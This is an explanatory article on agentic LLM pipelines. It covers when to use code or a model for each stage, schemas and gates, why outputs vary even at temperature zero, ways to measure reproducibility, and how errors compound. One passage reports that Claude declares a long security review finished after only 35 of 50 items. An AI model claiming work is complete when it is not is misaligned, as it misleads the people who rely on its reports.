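# Code or language model: deciding which steps of an agentic pipeline to program and which to delegate

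## What does it mean for code, or a model, to decide a step in a pipeline?

An agentic pipeline is a computer process that produces a result or takes an action in several stages, at least one of which calls a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to written instructions called a prompt. Businesses use such pipelines to sort email, extract figures from invoices, review software changes and answer customers. Each stage is one step, with an input, an output and a way to decide what happens next. In a programmatic stage, fixed code does the work, such as a rule, a database lookup or a test, and no model runs. In an LLM-mediated stage, a model produces the output while the pipeline is running.

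*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a small pipeline on n8n, a platform where users build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. Every fifteen minutes, code fetches new Gmail messages. A model reads each message and assigns it to a category such as high priority, inquiry or billing. Code sends the message down the branch for that category, where another model call drafts a reply using a prompt for that kind of message. Code then labels the message and saves the reply as a draft in the thread, so nothing goes out until a person sends it.

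The builder of a pipeline chooses between code and a model for each step. The builder can ask a model to do nearly anything a script would do, including looping over a list or comparing two dates, but can replace the model with code only where someone can write down the rule.

### Tool calls, schemas and gates

A language model on its own only produces text. To look something up or change something, it needs a tool, which is a function that the builder has described to it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model responds to a question about the weather by naming a tool, `get_weather`, and two arguments, "San Francisco, CA" and "celsius", and the application's code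 looks up the weather. Even when a model picks the action, code executes it, so the builder can write that code to refuse a request.

A schema is a machine-checkable description of the form an output must have, such as its named fields and their types. Later stages depend on it, because a program that needs a number in a field called `amount_due` cannot use a paragraph about the invoice. *Structured Outputs*, a feature of OpenAI's API, ensures that the model omits no required field and returns no value outside a permitted list. This guarantee covers only form, so if the figure on the invoice is 1,040 and the model returns 1,400, the output still satisfies the schema.

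A gate is a check between two stages that accepts a result, rejects it or escalates it, usually to a person. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang used the word in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) for a programmatic check between two model calls. One of their examples is a pipeline that writes an outline, checks it against set criteria, and only then writes the document. A gate can also contain a model or wait for a person. Tang and colleagues describe an n8n template that asks a person to approve AI-edited content over Slack or email. It has one branch for approval, one for rejection, and one that alerts a manager when nobody answers in time.

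### Four decisions

A component decides something in a pipeline when its output determines what the pipeline does. There are four such decisions, and a builder can assign each one separately to code or to a model.

A model can decide what an input means. In an email pipeline, for example, it can decide that a message is about billing. Code that searches for the word "invoice" would miss the customer who asks about "that charge from last month". Reading and writing of this sort make up much of what people use models for. Among 6,003 public n8n templates that involve a language model, Tang and colleagues found that the main task was text generation in 31 percent, information extraction in 18 percent and classification in 10 percent. Planning or carrying out several steps was the main task in 17 percent.

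Code or a model can also decide which stage runs next, which tool it uses, and whether to retry after a failure. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A short loop in code visits every page once. If a model controls the loop instead, it chooses the next step at each turn, and in the paper's example it fetches the first page twice and skips the fifth.

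Someone or something must then judge whether a result is good enough. Code can test whether a number lies within a range or whether a program passes its tests. A second model call can judge qualities that can't be reduced to a test and send the work back with comments, as Schluntz and Zhang suggest for literary translation. Many builders do little to handle failures in a model's output. Tang and colleagues found some kind of error handling in 1,829 of the 6,003 templates, but could trace it to a model's output in only 684. They traced conservatively and left out ordinary conditional checks that led to no error setting, so the true amount of checking is higher.

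The last decision is when to stop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a loop that runs until an exit condition holds. The model can end the run by giving a reply that requests no further tool, or code can end it, for example after a maximum number of turns. A turn limit can cut off a job that was going well, while a model can finish too early. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes runs in which Claude declares a long job done after partial progress, such as 35 of the 50 items in a security review. A counter in code would have detected that 15 items remained.

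Orchestration means deciding what comes next and when to stop. In deterministic orchestration, fixed code makes both decisions, even if individual stages call a model. In LLM-controlled orchestration, the model makes them while the pipeline runs.

### From a plain script to a model that directs itself

Pipelines differ in how many of the four decisions a model makes. Microsoft describes a range from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything" in the documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building such systems, and places most real applications somewhere in between.

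| Decision | Plain script | Fixed code with bounded model calls | Model that directs its own steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the input means | Code | Model, within a schema | Model |
| What to do next | Code | Code, sometimes branching on the model's answer | Model |
| Whether the result is good enough | Code | Usually code, sometimes a second model or a person | Model, often with some gates in code |
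| When to stop | Code | Code | Model, up to a limit in code |

The middle column depends on the bounded model call, in which code fixes the trigger, the prompt template and the output format beforehand. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bounded tool call" because the program uses the model as a tool. This reverses the ordinary tool call, where the model requests something and code supplies it.

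The model can still influence the route when the code is fixed. In the email pipeline, code chooses the branch based on the category the model returned, so a wrong category sends the message down the wrong branch. But the model cannot add a branch that nobody wrote, or repeat a stage because the last answer looked odd.

Either code or a model can decide the steps of the same job. Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes the job of watching a Slack channel where engineers at the company Imprint post code changes for review, and adding a "merged" emoji once a change no longer needs attention. Larson first gave the whole job to a model, which used tools to read the last ten messages, extract the links, look up each one on GitHub and add the emoji. This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked changes that nobody had merged, and colleagues then stopped looking at those changes.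 The system now has a setting for each job, `coordinator: llm` or `coordinator: script`. The script can use the same tools and can still call a model where an engineer wants one. The emoji job needed no interpretation, because GitHub already records whether a change has been merged.

Public templates give some idea of how pipelines divide decisions between code and models in practice. Tang and colleagues examined what happens between a model's output and an outside action, such as sending a message or writing to a database. In 41.8 percent of templates, the output first passes through code, at least a condition or a parser. In 26.5 percent, it reaches the action directly. Another 22.7 percent have no path from the model to an action, and 2.8 percent require human approval. The most common arrangement, in 27 percent of cases, has code both before and after the model. The 26.5 percent figure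 probably undercounts templates with an unchecked path, because a template with both a checked path and a direct path was counted as checked. The sample also leans toward tutorials and demonstrations, and a template records how somebody designed a pipeline, which may differ from how it runs.

### "Workflows" and "agents"

Most practitioners describe this range with two words, "workflow" and "agent". *Building effective agents*, by Schluntz and Zhang, defines workflows as systems in which predefined code paths orchestrate the models and tools, and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In a blog note of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the post because most people who said "agent" seemed to assume that everyone else shared their definition. LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for such systems, still distinguishes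 workflows, which follow predetermined code paths, from agents, which define their own.

In the table above, the right-hand column describes an agent and the middle column describes a workflow. The two differ only in orchestration. A workflow can leave all the reading, writing and judging to models, so a buyer or an auditor can learn little from the term "workflow" about how much a result depends on a model's output.

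Writers also use "workflow" in different ways. OpenAI uses it for any sequence of steps toward a user's goal, and calls the system that carries out those steps an agent. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) includes workflows whose whole structure keeps changing as they interact with their environment, which is hard to reconcile with predefined code paths. Schluntz and Zhang themselves list as a workflow a system in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks and delegates them to other models, though no code fixes those subtasks beforehand. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), on sorting goods into customs codes, adds "deterministic" to make clear that its stages are fixed and the model works only inside narrow sub-tasks. The terms "deterministic orchestration" and "LLM-controlled orchestration" are clumsier,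 but they specify whether code or a model controls the sequence of steps.

Newer products are even harder to classify with these two words. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can write a script for the task at hand. A separate program then runs the script, which starts dozens or hundreds of further model sessions. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* lists the script as deciding what runs next in this mode, but a model wrote that script minutes earlier. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes a usable test based on who controls the next action at runtime. Orchestration is scripted if the system carries out a plan without deviation, even if a model wrote the plan, but not if the model can revise the plan midway. The article also describes mixtures, such as an agent that handles one stage of a fixed pipeline,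 or a fixed pipeline that an agent can call as a tool. In these, control of the next action varies by stage.

Anthropic's documentation includes a short script of this kind, which checks whether each part of a web application verifies who is making a request. A model session lists the files in a folder, using a schema that requires the output to be a list of text strings. A loop in code then starts an audit for each file on the list, without skipping any. But if the model session left a file off the list, the script never audits that file and still finishes normally.

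### A worked example: approving a drug

Trooskens and colleagues give a fuller example in an appendix. In their approach, a model writes a pipeline's code once, before deployment, and the code then runs without a model except for bounded calls. The example pipeline handles prior authorisation, the approval that a health insurer requires before paying for certain treatments. In this case, the treatment is a GLP-1 agonist, a type of drug for type 2 diabetes and obesity.

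The pipeline starts with a text summary of the patient's chart. A bounded model call turns the text into four fields: whether the patient has a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, the A1C value (a percentage that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months), the body-mass index (BMI), and whether "step therapy" has failed, meaning that the patient has already tried the treatment the insurer wants first, without success. Code then inspects the A1C value and sends the case to a human reviewer unless it lies between 3 and 20. After that comes the coverage rule, which in plain words is:

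- Approve if the patient has type 2 diabetes.
- Otherwise approve if BMI is at least 30 and step therapy has failed.
- Otherwise deny.

Finally, the pipeline logs the decision. The model makes only one of the four decisions, which is what the chart means. Code sets the order of the stages, applies the gate and ends the run. The code is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same answer for the same four fields.

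Suppose a patient has an A1C of 5.4 and a BMI of 27, and her chart mentions that her mother has type 2 diabetes. The model misreads that sentence and returns "true" for the diagnosis. The output is valid because the schema allows true or false, and it passes the gate because the A1C value is plausible. The rule then approves her at its first line, with type 2 diabetes as the reason, and will do so every time it receives those four fields. If the model had read the chart correctly, she would have failed both conditions and been denied.

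The pipeline already contained evidence against the diagnosis, since an A1C of 5.4 is normal. But the code only checks that the value is possible for a human being, and the rule never uses it. A better gate would compare the two fields and escalate any diagnosis of diabetes that comes with a normal A1C. It would also escalate diabetics whose treatment is working, and somebody would have to review those cases. The schema could also allow a third answer, "unclear", which would at least let the model report an ambiguous chart.

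The fixed code also has faults. The specification calls for a check that BMI lies between 10 and 100, but the code in the appendix omits it. If the model turned a BMI of 27.0 into 270, the rule would treat the patient as obese and would approve if step therapy had failed. If a chart yields no A1C value, the code skips the blood-sugar check. These are ordinary programming mistakes in a short illustration, and a reviewer can find them by reading a page of code, which makes them easier to catch than a model's misreading. Until someone corrects them, they will recur whenever the same inputs do.

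The main limit, as Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge, is that schema validation catches structural errors but cannot detect a well-formed value that is false. Tang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from an n8n template that processes invoices. In that template, code repairs the format of the model's output, normalises the numbers, looks for duplicates, compares each invoice with a database and sends ambiguous cases to a person. None of these steps compares the extracted amount with the original document.

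The log in the drug example would not help much to explain the decision afterwards, because it holds only the decision and the rule's version number, not the chart text or the four fields. A trace is a full record of a run, with its steps, tool calls, arguments and results in order, and it would show where "true" came from. Traces also matter for reproducibility, which is how far repeated runs on the same input agree. This pipeline could run the same stages in the same order twice and still approve the patient once and deny her once, if the model read the chart differently the second time.

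## Will a pipeline with model stages give the same result twice?

A programmed stage gives the same output for the same input as long as it does not depend on a clock, a random number or outside data. A model stage, such as the one that reads the chart in the drug-approval pipeline, may not, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Its wording will usually differ between runs, though its final answer often stays the same.

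### Why identical input can produce different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has score yᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

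P(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a 73 percent chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and more than 99.99 percent at 0.1. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

Many builders therefore set the temperature to zero and expect identical output, but some recent models don't offer the setting. GPT-5 has no temperature control (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025). Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default, according to Anthropic's release notes. The routing service OpenRouter accepts requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that set a temperature, but silently ignores the value. Software between the pipeline and the model can also lose the value. A bug in Agno, a toolkit for building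 agents, treated a temperature of 0 as "not set", so Claude ran at its default of about 1.0 and the builder saw no error (*Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output*, 2026).

Even a true zero temperature does not guarantee identical output, because the model's scores can shift. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. A model's scores depend on a very large number of such sums.

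Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced the changing order to how servers batch requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and its graphics processors (GPUs) divide up each sum according to the size of the batch. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a GPU may add a lone request's four numbers as (a+b)+(c+d), with each half on a different part of the chip, but it adds them in sequence as a+b+c+d when three other requests share the batch. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

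Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary in this case because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of that explanation, but when the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) also reports deterministic results from a small Llama model that the team ran on its own GPUs without the usual serving optimisations. The cause matters in practice because engineers can control how a server groups its requests.

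The rounding differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent in another. After that word, the two runs are continuing different texts. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". At 1,000 tokens there were 80 different versions, and the most common had appeared 78 times.

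Different hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three of the contest's 30 problems. On a larger mathematics test the standard deviation was 1 point. Models that write out long reasoning varied more than those that answer briefly.

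The model behind a name can also change without notice. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023. But users sometimes suspect a change that didn't happen. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison reposted, that the servers were still loading the same model file as at launch.

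A builder can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` in Anthropic's migration guide, but the provider still controls the hardware and serving software. A routing service may also send requests for the same model to different companies' servers. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, identified this as a source of error and fixed the provider for each model.

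Finally, the input may change between runs. Larson's emoji job reads the last ten messages in a Slack channel, which may be different an hour later. Tools can also time out or return updated data, unless the pipeline replays stored results from a log. *EnvPilot* (2026) tested an agent that sets up software environments. In three runs at temperature zero, the agent succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 of 112 tasks. The model, network delays and changing responses from outside services may all have contributed to the variation, and the test cannot separate them. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, removed this source of variation by resetting the applications to an identical state before every run. One model still scored 0.000 and 0.679 on two runs of the same task.

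### What deterministic inference fixes, and what it costs

Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, is deterministic when the output depends only on the request, whatever else the server is doing. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers then came out identical. The new routines were slower. A test job took 26 seconds on the standard server, 55 seconds with the first version of the routines and 42 with an improved one.

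LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, a widely used serving program, added a deterministic mode, which was 34 percent slower on average. Each request can carry a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so output repeats even at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and for reproducing results.

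In this mode, a single request that needs deterministic output can slow down all the others. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eleven requests run together, only one of which needed deterministic output. Total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. The paper's system generates text at normal speed and then checks only the requests that need deterministic output. It replays a block of recent tokens at a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the replay produces a different token, the system keeps the text up to the last match, takes the replay's token and continues from there. In the same test, it reached 911 tokens a second.

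Zhao and colleagues instead pad each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model writes. In one of their measurements, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds on a standard server, 88.4 with fixed-order routines and 32.6 with padding. Padding was much faster than the fixed-order routines, but the step still took two-thirds longer than normal. The guarantee also covers only one configuration. Changing the GPU type, the number of GPUs the model is split across, the software version or the number format can change the output.

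Using more precise numbers makes results more consistent across different machines. Yuan and colleagues found that with 16-bit numbers, over 90 percent of one model's answers on the larger mathematics test diverged somewhere across the twelve set-ups, compared with 2.2 percent with 32-bit numbers. Full 32-bit inference doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34 percent less memory than full 32-bit inference and keeps divergence below 3.4 percent. More precision makes rounding less likely to flip a near-tie, but cannot rule it out.

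A builder who rents a model through an API depends on the provider to offer these fixes. They also work only if the input is identical to the last character. A prompt that includes today's date changes every day, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capitalisation substantially affected performance. Deterministic inference also repeats mistakes. If the model takes the mother's diabetes for the patient's, it will do so every time it reads that chart, and an auditor could only reproduce the wrong approval, not correct it, by running the model again.

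### Same text, trace, result or correctness

"The same result twice" can mean several things. Two runs of the drug pipeline have:

- the same text if the model wrote exactly the same characters;
- the same trace if the same stages and tool calls occurred in the same order, with the same arguments and results;
- the same final result if both approved the patient or both denied her;
- the same correctness if both decisions were right or both were wrong.

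A builder rarely needs all four. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that the differences that matter are those that persist into later processing.

Atil and colleagues measured separately how often models repeated their text and how often they repeated their answers. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each at temperature zero. On one set, about joke versions of band and film names, GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times for 95 percent of the questions, but it did not produce identical text all ten times for any question. A program that reads only the chosen option would therefore have received fairly stable input, even though a test comparing the full text would have failed on every question.

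Repeatable answers are not necessarily correct. On college mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer all ten times for 89 percent of questions, but its median accuracy was 38 percent. GPT-4o did so for only 50 percent of questions, but its median accuracy was 69 percent. A builder who chose between them on reproducibility alone would have picked the less accurate model. Both models are old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

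A model stage's output can also vary between runs while its error rate stays about the same. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports three runs in which GPT-5 wrote software test cases. The cases could differ from run to run, but about 96 percent were valid each time.

Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs tended to agree less across repeated runs, in both text and answers. This is a correlation across models and tasks, so it doesn't prove that length is the cause, but it suggests that a bounded model call returning four short fields will give the same result more often than one that writes a page.

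Traces need their own measures, because an agent can call the same tools with different arguments. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email or scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences came from the models. Yagubyan left the temperature at 1.0, the usual default, to measure agents as people deploy them.

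The first measure, tool-sequence similarity, compares the ordered lists of tool names from two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. If one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another does the same after searching the inbox, they differ by one insertion in a list of three and score 0.67. The second measure, argument consistency, compares the arguments at each step. It divides the number of arguments the two runs share by the number of distinct arguments across both. Two calendar entries with the same date and time but different titles share two of four distinct arguments and score 0.5.

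Average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87, and average argument consistency was 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but their arguments varied more. Their final messages to the user were identical less than 5 percent of the time. Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from how Yagubyan built the measures. One reworded title halves the argument score in the calendar example, and a step where two runs call different tools also counts as zero for arguments.

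Vague instructions made the arguments less consistent. Their consistency score was 0.52 on requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 percent of the time.

Yagubyan also found that consistent agents succeeded more often. Combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90 percent, against 61 percent for the rest. A hard task may lower both consistency and success, so making the sequences steadier would not necessarily make an agent more accurate. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with success, and Yagubyan calls this kind of variation benign. That seems too strong for many pipelines, since the argument that varies could be the amount on an invoice. The scoring ignored harmless differences in wording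 but counted a wrong recipient or date as a failure where it checked for one.

### How far scores move between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues studied longer tasks, in which an agent tries to fix a reported fault in real software and automated tests check the repair. They combined three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass results back to it. Each combination attempted all 500 tasks in a standard benchmark ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs.

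Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4 percent at zero, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings.

A small difference between two runs can decide whether the task succeeds. Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature zero, to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, later put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

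An average over 500 tasks hides much of this variation, because a failure on one task can offset a success on another. DeepSWE-preview with its better scaffold solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. It solved the difference, 37.4 percent, on some attempts but not others, so a customer with one of those tasks would see inconsistent results even if the overall score barely moved.

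Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical spread in this study, detecting a real 2-point improvement between two versions of a pipeline takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Large differences need far fewer runs. If a team replaces a model stage with code and the score rises by 2 points in a single run, the team can't yet tell whether the change helped.

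### A reproducibility score that measured wording

Dhage tested whether code around an agent makes its traces more repeatable, using two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, on two synthetic tasks. One task was to calculate expected credit losses on twelve loans, four of them deliberately invalid. The other was to classify ten contract clauses by keyword. Each task had four steps in a fixed order: load the data, validate it, calculate or classify, and write a report.

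In the baseline, the model chose its own tools and steps. In the second version, code fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, checked the outputs and limited retries. The third version also required the model to submit a plan listing each step and its tool, and code compared the plan with the permitted sequence before any tool could run. If the plan did not match, the model could submit up to two more by default.

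Dhage ran each combination of task and model 100 times in each version. The reproducibility rate is the share of runs whose complete trace exactly matched the most common trace in its group.

| Task and model | Baseline | Fixed steps and tools | With plan check | Tokens, plan check vs baseline | Latency, plan check vs baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit loss, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 | −14.8% | −14.2% |
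| Contract clauses, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 | −16.7% | −24.7% |
| Credit loss, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 | −15.9% | +47.0% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 | −16.5% | +41.4% |

Fixed steps and tools significantly improved reproducibility for Gemma on credit losses and significantly worsened it for both models on contract clauses. The small rise for Qwen on credit losses was not significant. With the plan check, three of the four combinations of model and task reached 1.000. The fourth, Qwen on credit losses, scored 0.980 according to the paper's results section, because in two runs the model never called a required tool despite the retries. The abstract gives 1.000 for all four.

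Dhage looked at the parts of the trace separately and found that, in successful runs of both the baseline and the fixed-step version, the tools, steps and outputs were already almost identical from run to run. The plan that the model wrote in free text before starting did vary. One run might write "load_document" and another "Load Document", and the exact-match score counted these as different traces even if everything afterwards was the same. Differences in that score therefore don't necessarily show that fixed steps make agents less predictable or that checking plans solves the problem.

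The plan check removes this variation because the system logs a standard version of each plan that passes, instead of the model's own words. Each task had only one permitted sequence, so every accepted plan for a given task produced the same log entry. The jump from 0.38 to 1.000 therefore mostly reflects a change in what the system logged. Task success, which does not depend on how plans are worded, was 0.97 to 1.00 before the plan check and 0.98 to 1.00 with it.

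Dhage attributes the earlier rises and falls to chance variation in how the models phrased their plans. But for Gemma on contract clauses, Dhage's own test shows that a drop this large would occur less than once in a thousand times if the fixed steps made no difference. It seems more likely that the new set-up changed how the model phrased its plans. Either way, the drop is not evidence that the model's actions became less stable.

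The experiment also provides little evidence about harder work. Both tasks follow one known path, so a script could call the four tools in order and produce the same trace every time. Dhage did not test tasks that branch or need judgement, or any of the leading proprietary models.

The plan check added only 2.4 to 4.7 percent to token use compared with fixed steps alone, so the total stayed about 15 to 17 percent below the baseline. Adding the check made Qwen's runs 12 to 21 percent faster and Gemma's 15 to 24 percent slower. Dhage suggests that Gemma needed more attempts to write a valid plan, but did not count the attempts. Extra attempts should also use extra tokens, but Gemma's token use rose only slightly more than Qwen's. All requests went through OpenRouter, so some of the delay may have come from shared servers.

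## How does an error in one stage affect the stages after it?

In the drug-approval pipeline, one misread sentence led to a wrong approval after the error passed through a gate and a rule. A longer pipeline has more places where such mistakes can start and where a check could stop them.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose a pipeline has n stages, each produces the right output with probability p, and one wrong output anywhere ruins the result. If the stages fail independently, the first two are both right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

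P(all n stages right) = pⁿ

Suppose every stage must be right for the pipeline to succeed, and errors are independent. If each stage is right 95 percent of the time, a ten-stage pipeline succeeds 60 percent of the time and a twenty-stage pipeline 36 percent. For ten stages to succeed 90 percent of the time, each would have to be right about 99 percent of the time. Correct code doesn't lower the success rate, so if seven of the ten stages were correct code and three were model calls that were right 95 percent of the time, the pipeline would succeed 86 percent of the time.

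Now add a gate after each stage. It catches a share c of wrong outputs, never rejects a right one, and sends each output it catches back for a fresh, independent attempt. Any attempt then ends in one of three ways:

- the output is right and passes, with probability p;
- the output is wrong and passes anyway, with probability (1 − p)(1 − c);
- the output is wrong and the gate catches it, with probability (1 − p)c, so the stage tries again.

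If retries are unlimited, the stage keeps going until something passes. The share of passing outputs that are right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, this is 0.95 / 0.96, or about 0.99, so a pipeline of ten such stages succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The retries add little work, because each stage needs 1.04 attempts on average.

In this arithmetic, a single check at the end does almost as well as a gate at every stage. If the check catches 80 percent of wrong final results and restarts the whole pipeline each time, 88 percent of the results it accepts are right. The pipeline then runs 14.7 stages on average, compared with 10.4 with a gate at every stage. The case for checking early therefore depends mostly on factors the formula omits, such as whether errors become harder to spot in later stages.

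Real pipelines also limit retries. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a process that stops altogether when one step runs out of attempts. Allowing more attempts makes stopping rarer, but only a better generator or a better check makes the accepted outputs more accurate.

### Errors that cluster

The formula pⁿ assumes that every input is equally hard. If half the inputs are easy and each stage gets them right 99 percent of the time, while the other half are hard and each stage gets them right 80 percent of the time, the average accuracy per stage is 89.5 percent. The formula then predicts 33 percent success over ten stages. The actual rate is 51 percent, because 90 percent of the easy inputs and 11 percent of the hard ones pass every stage. The pipeline succeeds more often than the formula predicts when errors cluster on hard inputs, but retrying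 a failed input will probably fail again.

This mixture can mislead anyone who reads reliability off a curve. In the example, 10.5 percent of runs fail at the first stage, but only 3.4 percent of the surviving runs fail at the tenth. The rate falls because most of the hard inputs have already failed, not because the later stages are safer.

Toby Ord applied the compounding idea to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person, its success rate halves with each fixed increase in that time. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with constant risk, can produce the same curve.

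Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore unlikely to succeed on the next try.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the compounding formula more directly, with nine models on four synthetic tasks of varying length. A constant success rate per step fitted the results better than a linear decline or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the formula's predictions for longer runs could be badly wrong. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps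 and 87 percent of the time at eight. Under the formula, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, which would give 76 percent at sixteen steps, but the measured rate was 13 percent.

Across the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Some of this fall is probably the same error counted again, because a wrong account balance at step five also makes the balance at step six wrong. The models are also old and small by current standards, so the exact rates matter less than the failure to predict results on long runs from short ones. A team that tests its pipeline on four-step cases can't safely calculate how well the pipeline will do on sixteen-step cases.

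Past errors may also cause new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the context, the text that the model reads before it writes. Keeping only the most recent turns helped considerably, but only because the task didn't depend on anything older. Mittal, however, found that success fell faster when the agent had a shortened history. Cutting the context removes old errors and old information together, so whether it helps depends on what the later stages need.

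### When a retry repeats the mistake

The 90 percent figure also assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. If a stage that gets an input wrong always gets it wrong in the same way, retrying doesn't help, and the pipeline has to stop or call a person. With the same p and c, 60 percent of ten-stage runs then finish with the right result, 7 percent finish with a wrong one, and 33 percent stop at a gate. The gates still stop most wrong results from going out, but somebody has to handle a third of the cases. Most pipelines probably fall between these two extremes.

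One reason that retries fail is that the failed attempt stays in the context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) quotes practitioners whose agents kept calling the same bad web address because it appeared in their history. The paper gives the first attempt a success rate p₀ and every later attempt a rate p₁, so the chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

If the first attempt and each retry have a 0.6 chance of success, at least one of three attempts succeeds 94 percent of the time. If the failed attempt lowers the chance for each retry to 0.3, that falls to 80 percent. Clearing the context before a retry avoids this loss. But if the model misreads the same input every time, the retry has to change something, for example by adding the gate's reason for rejecting the output.

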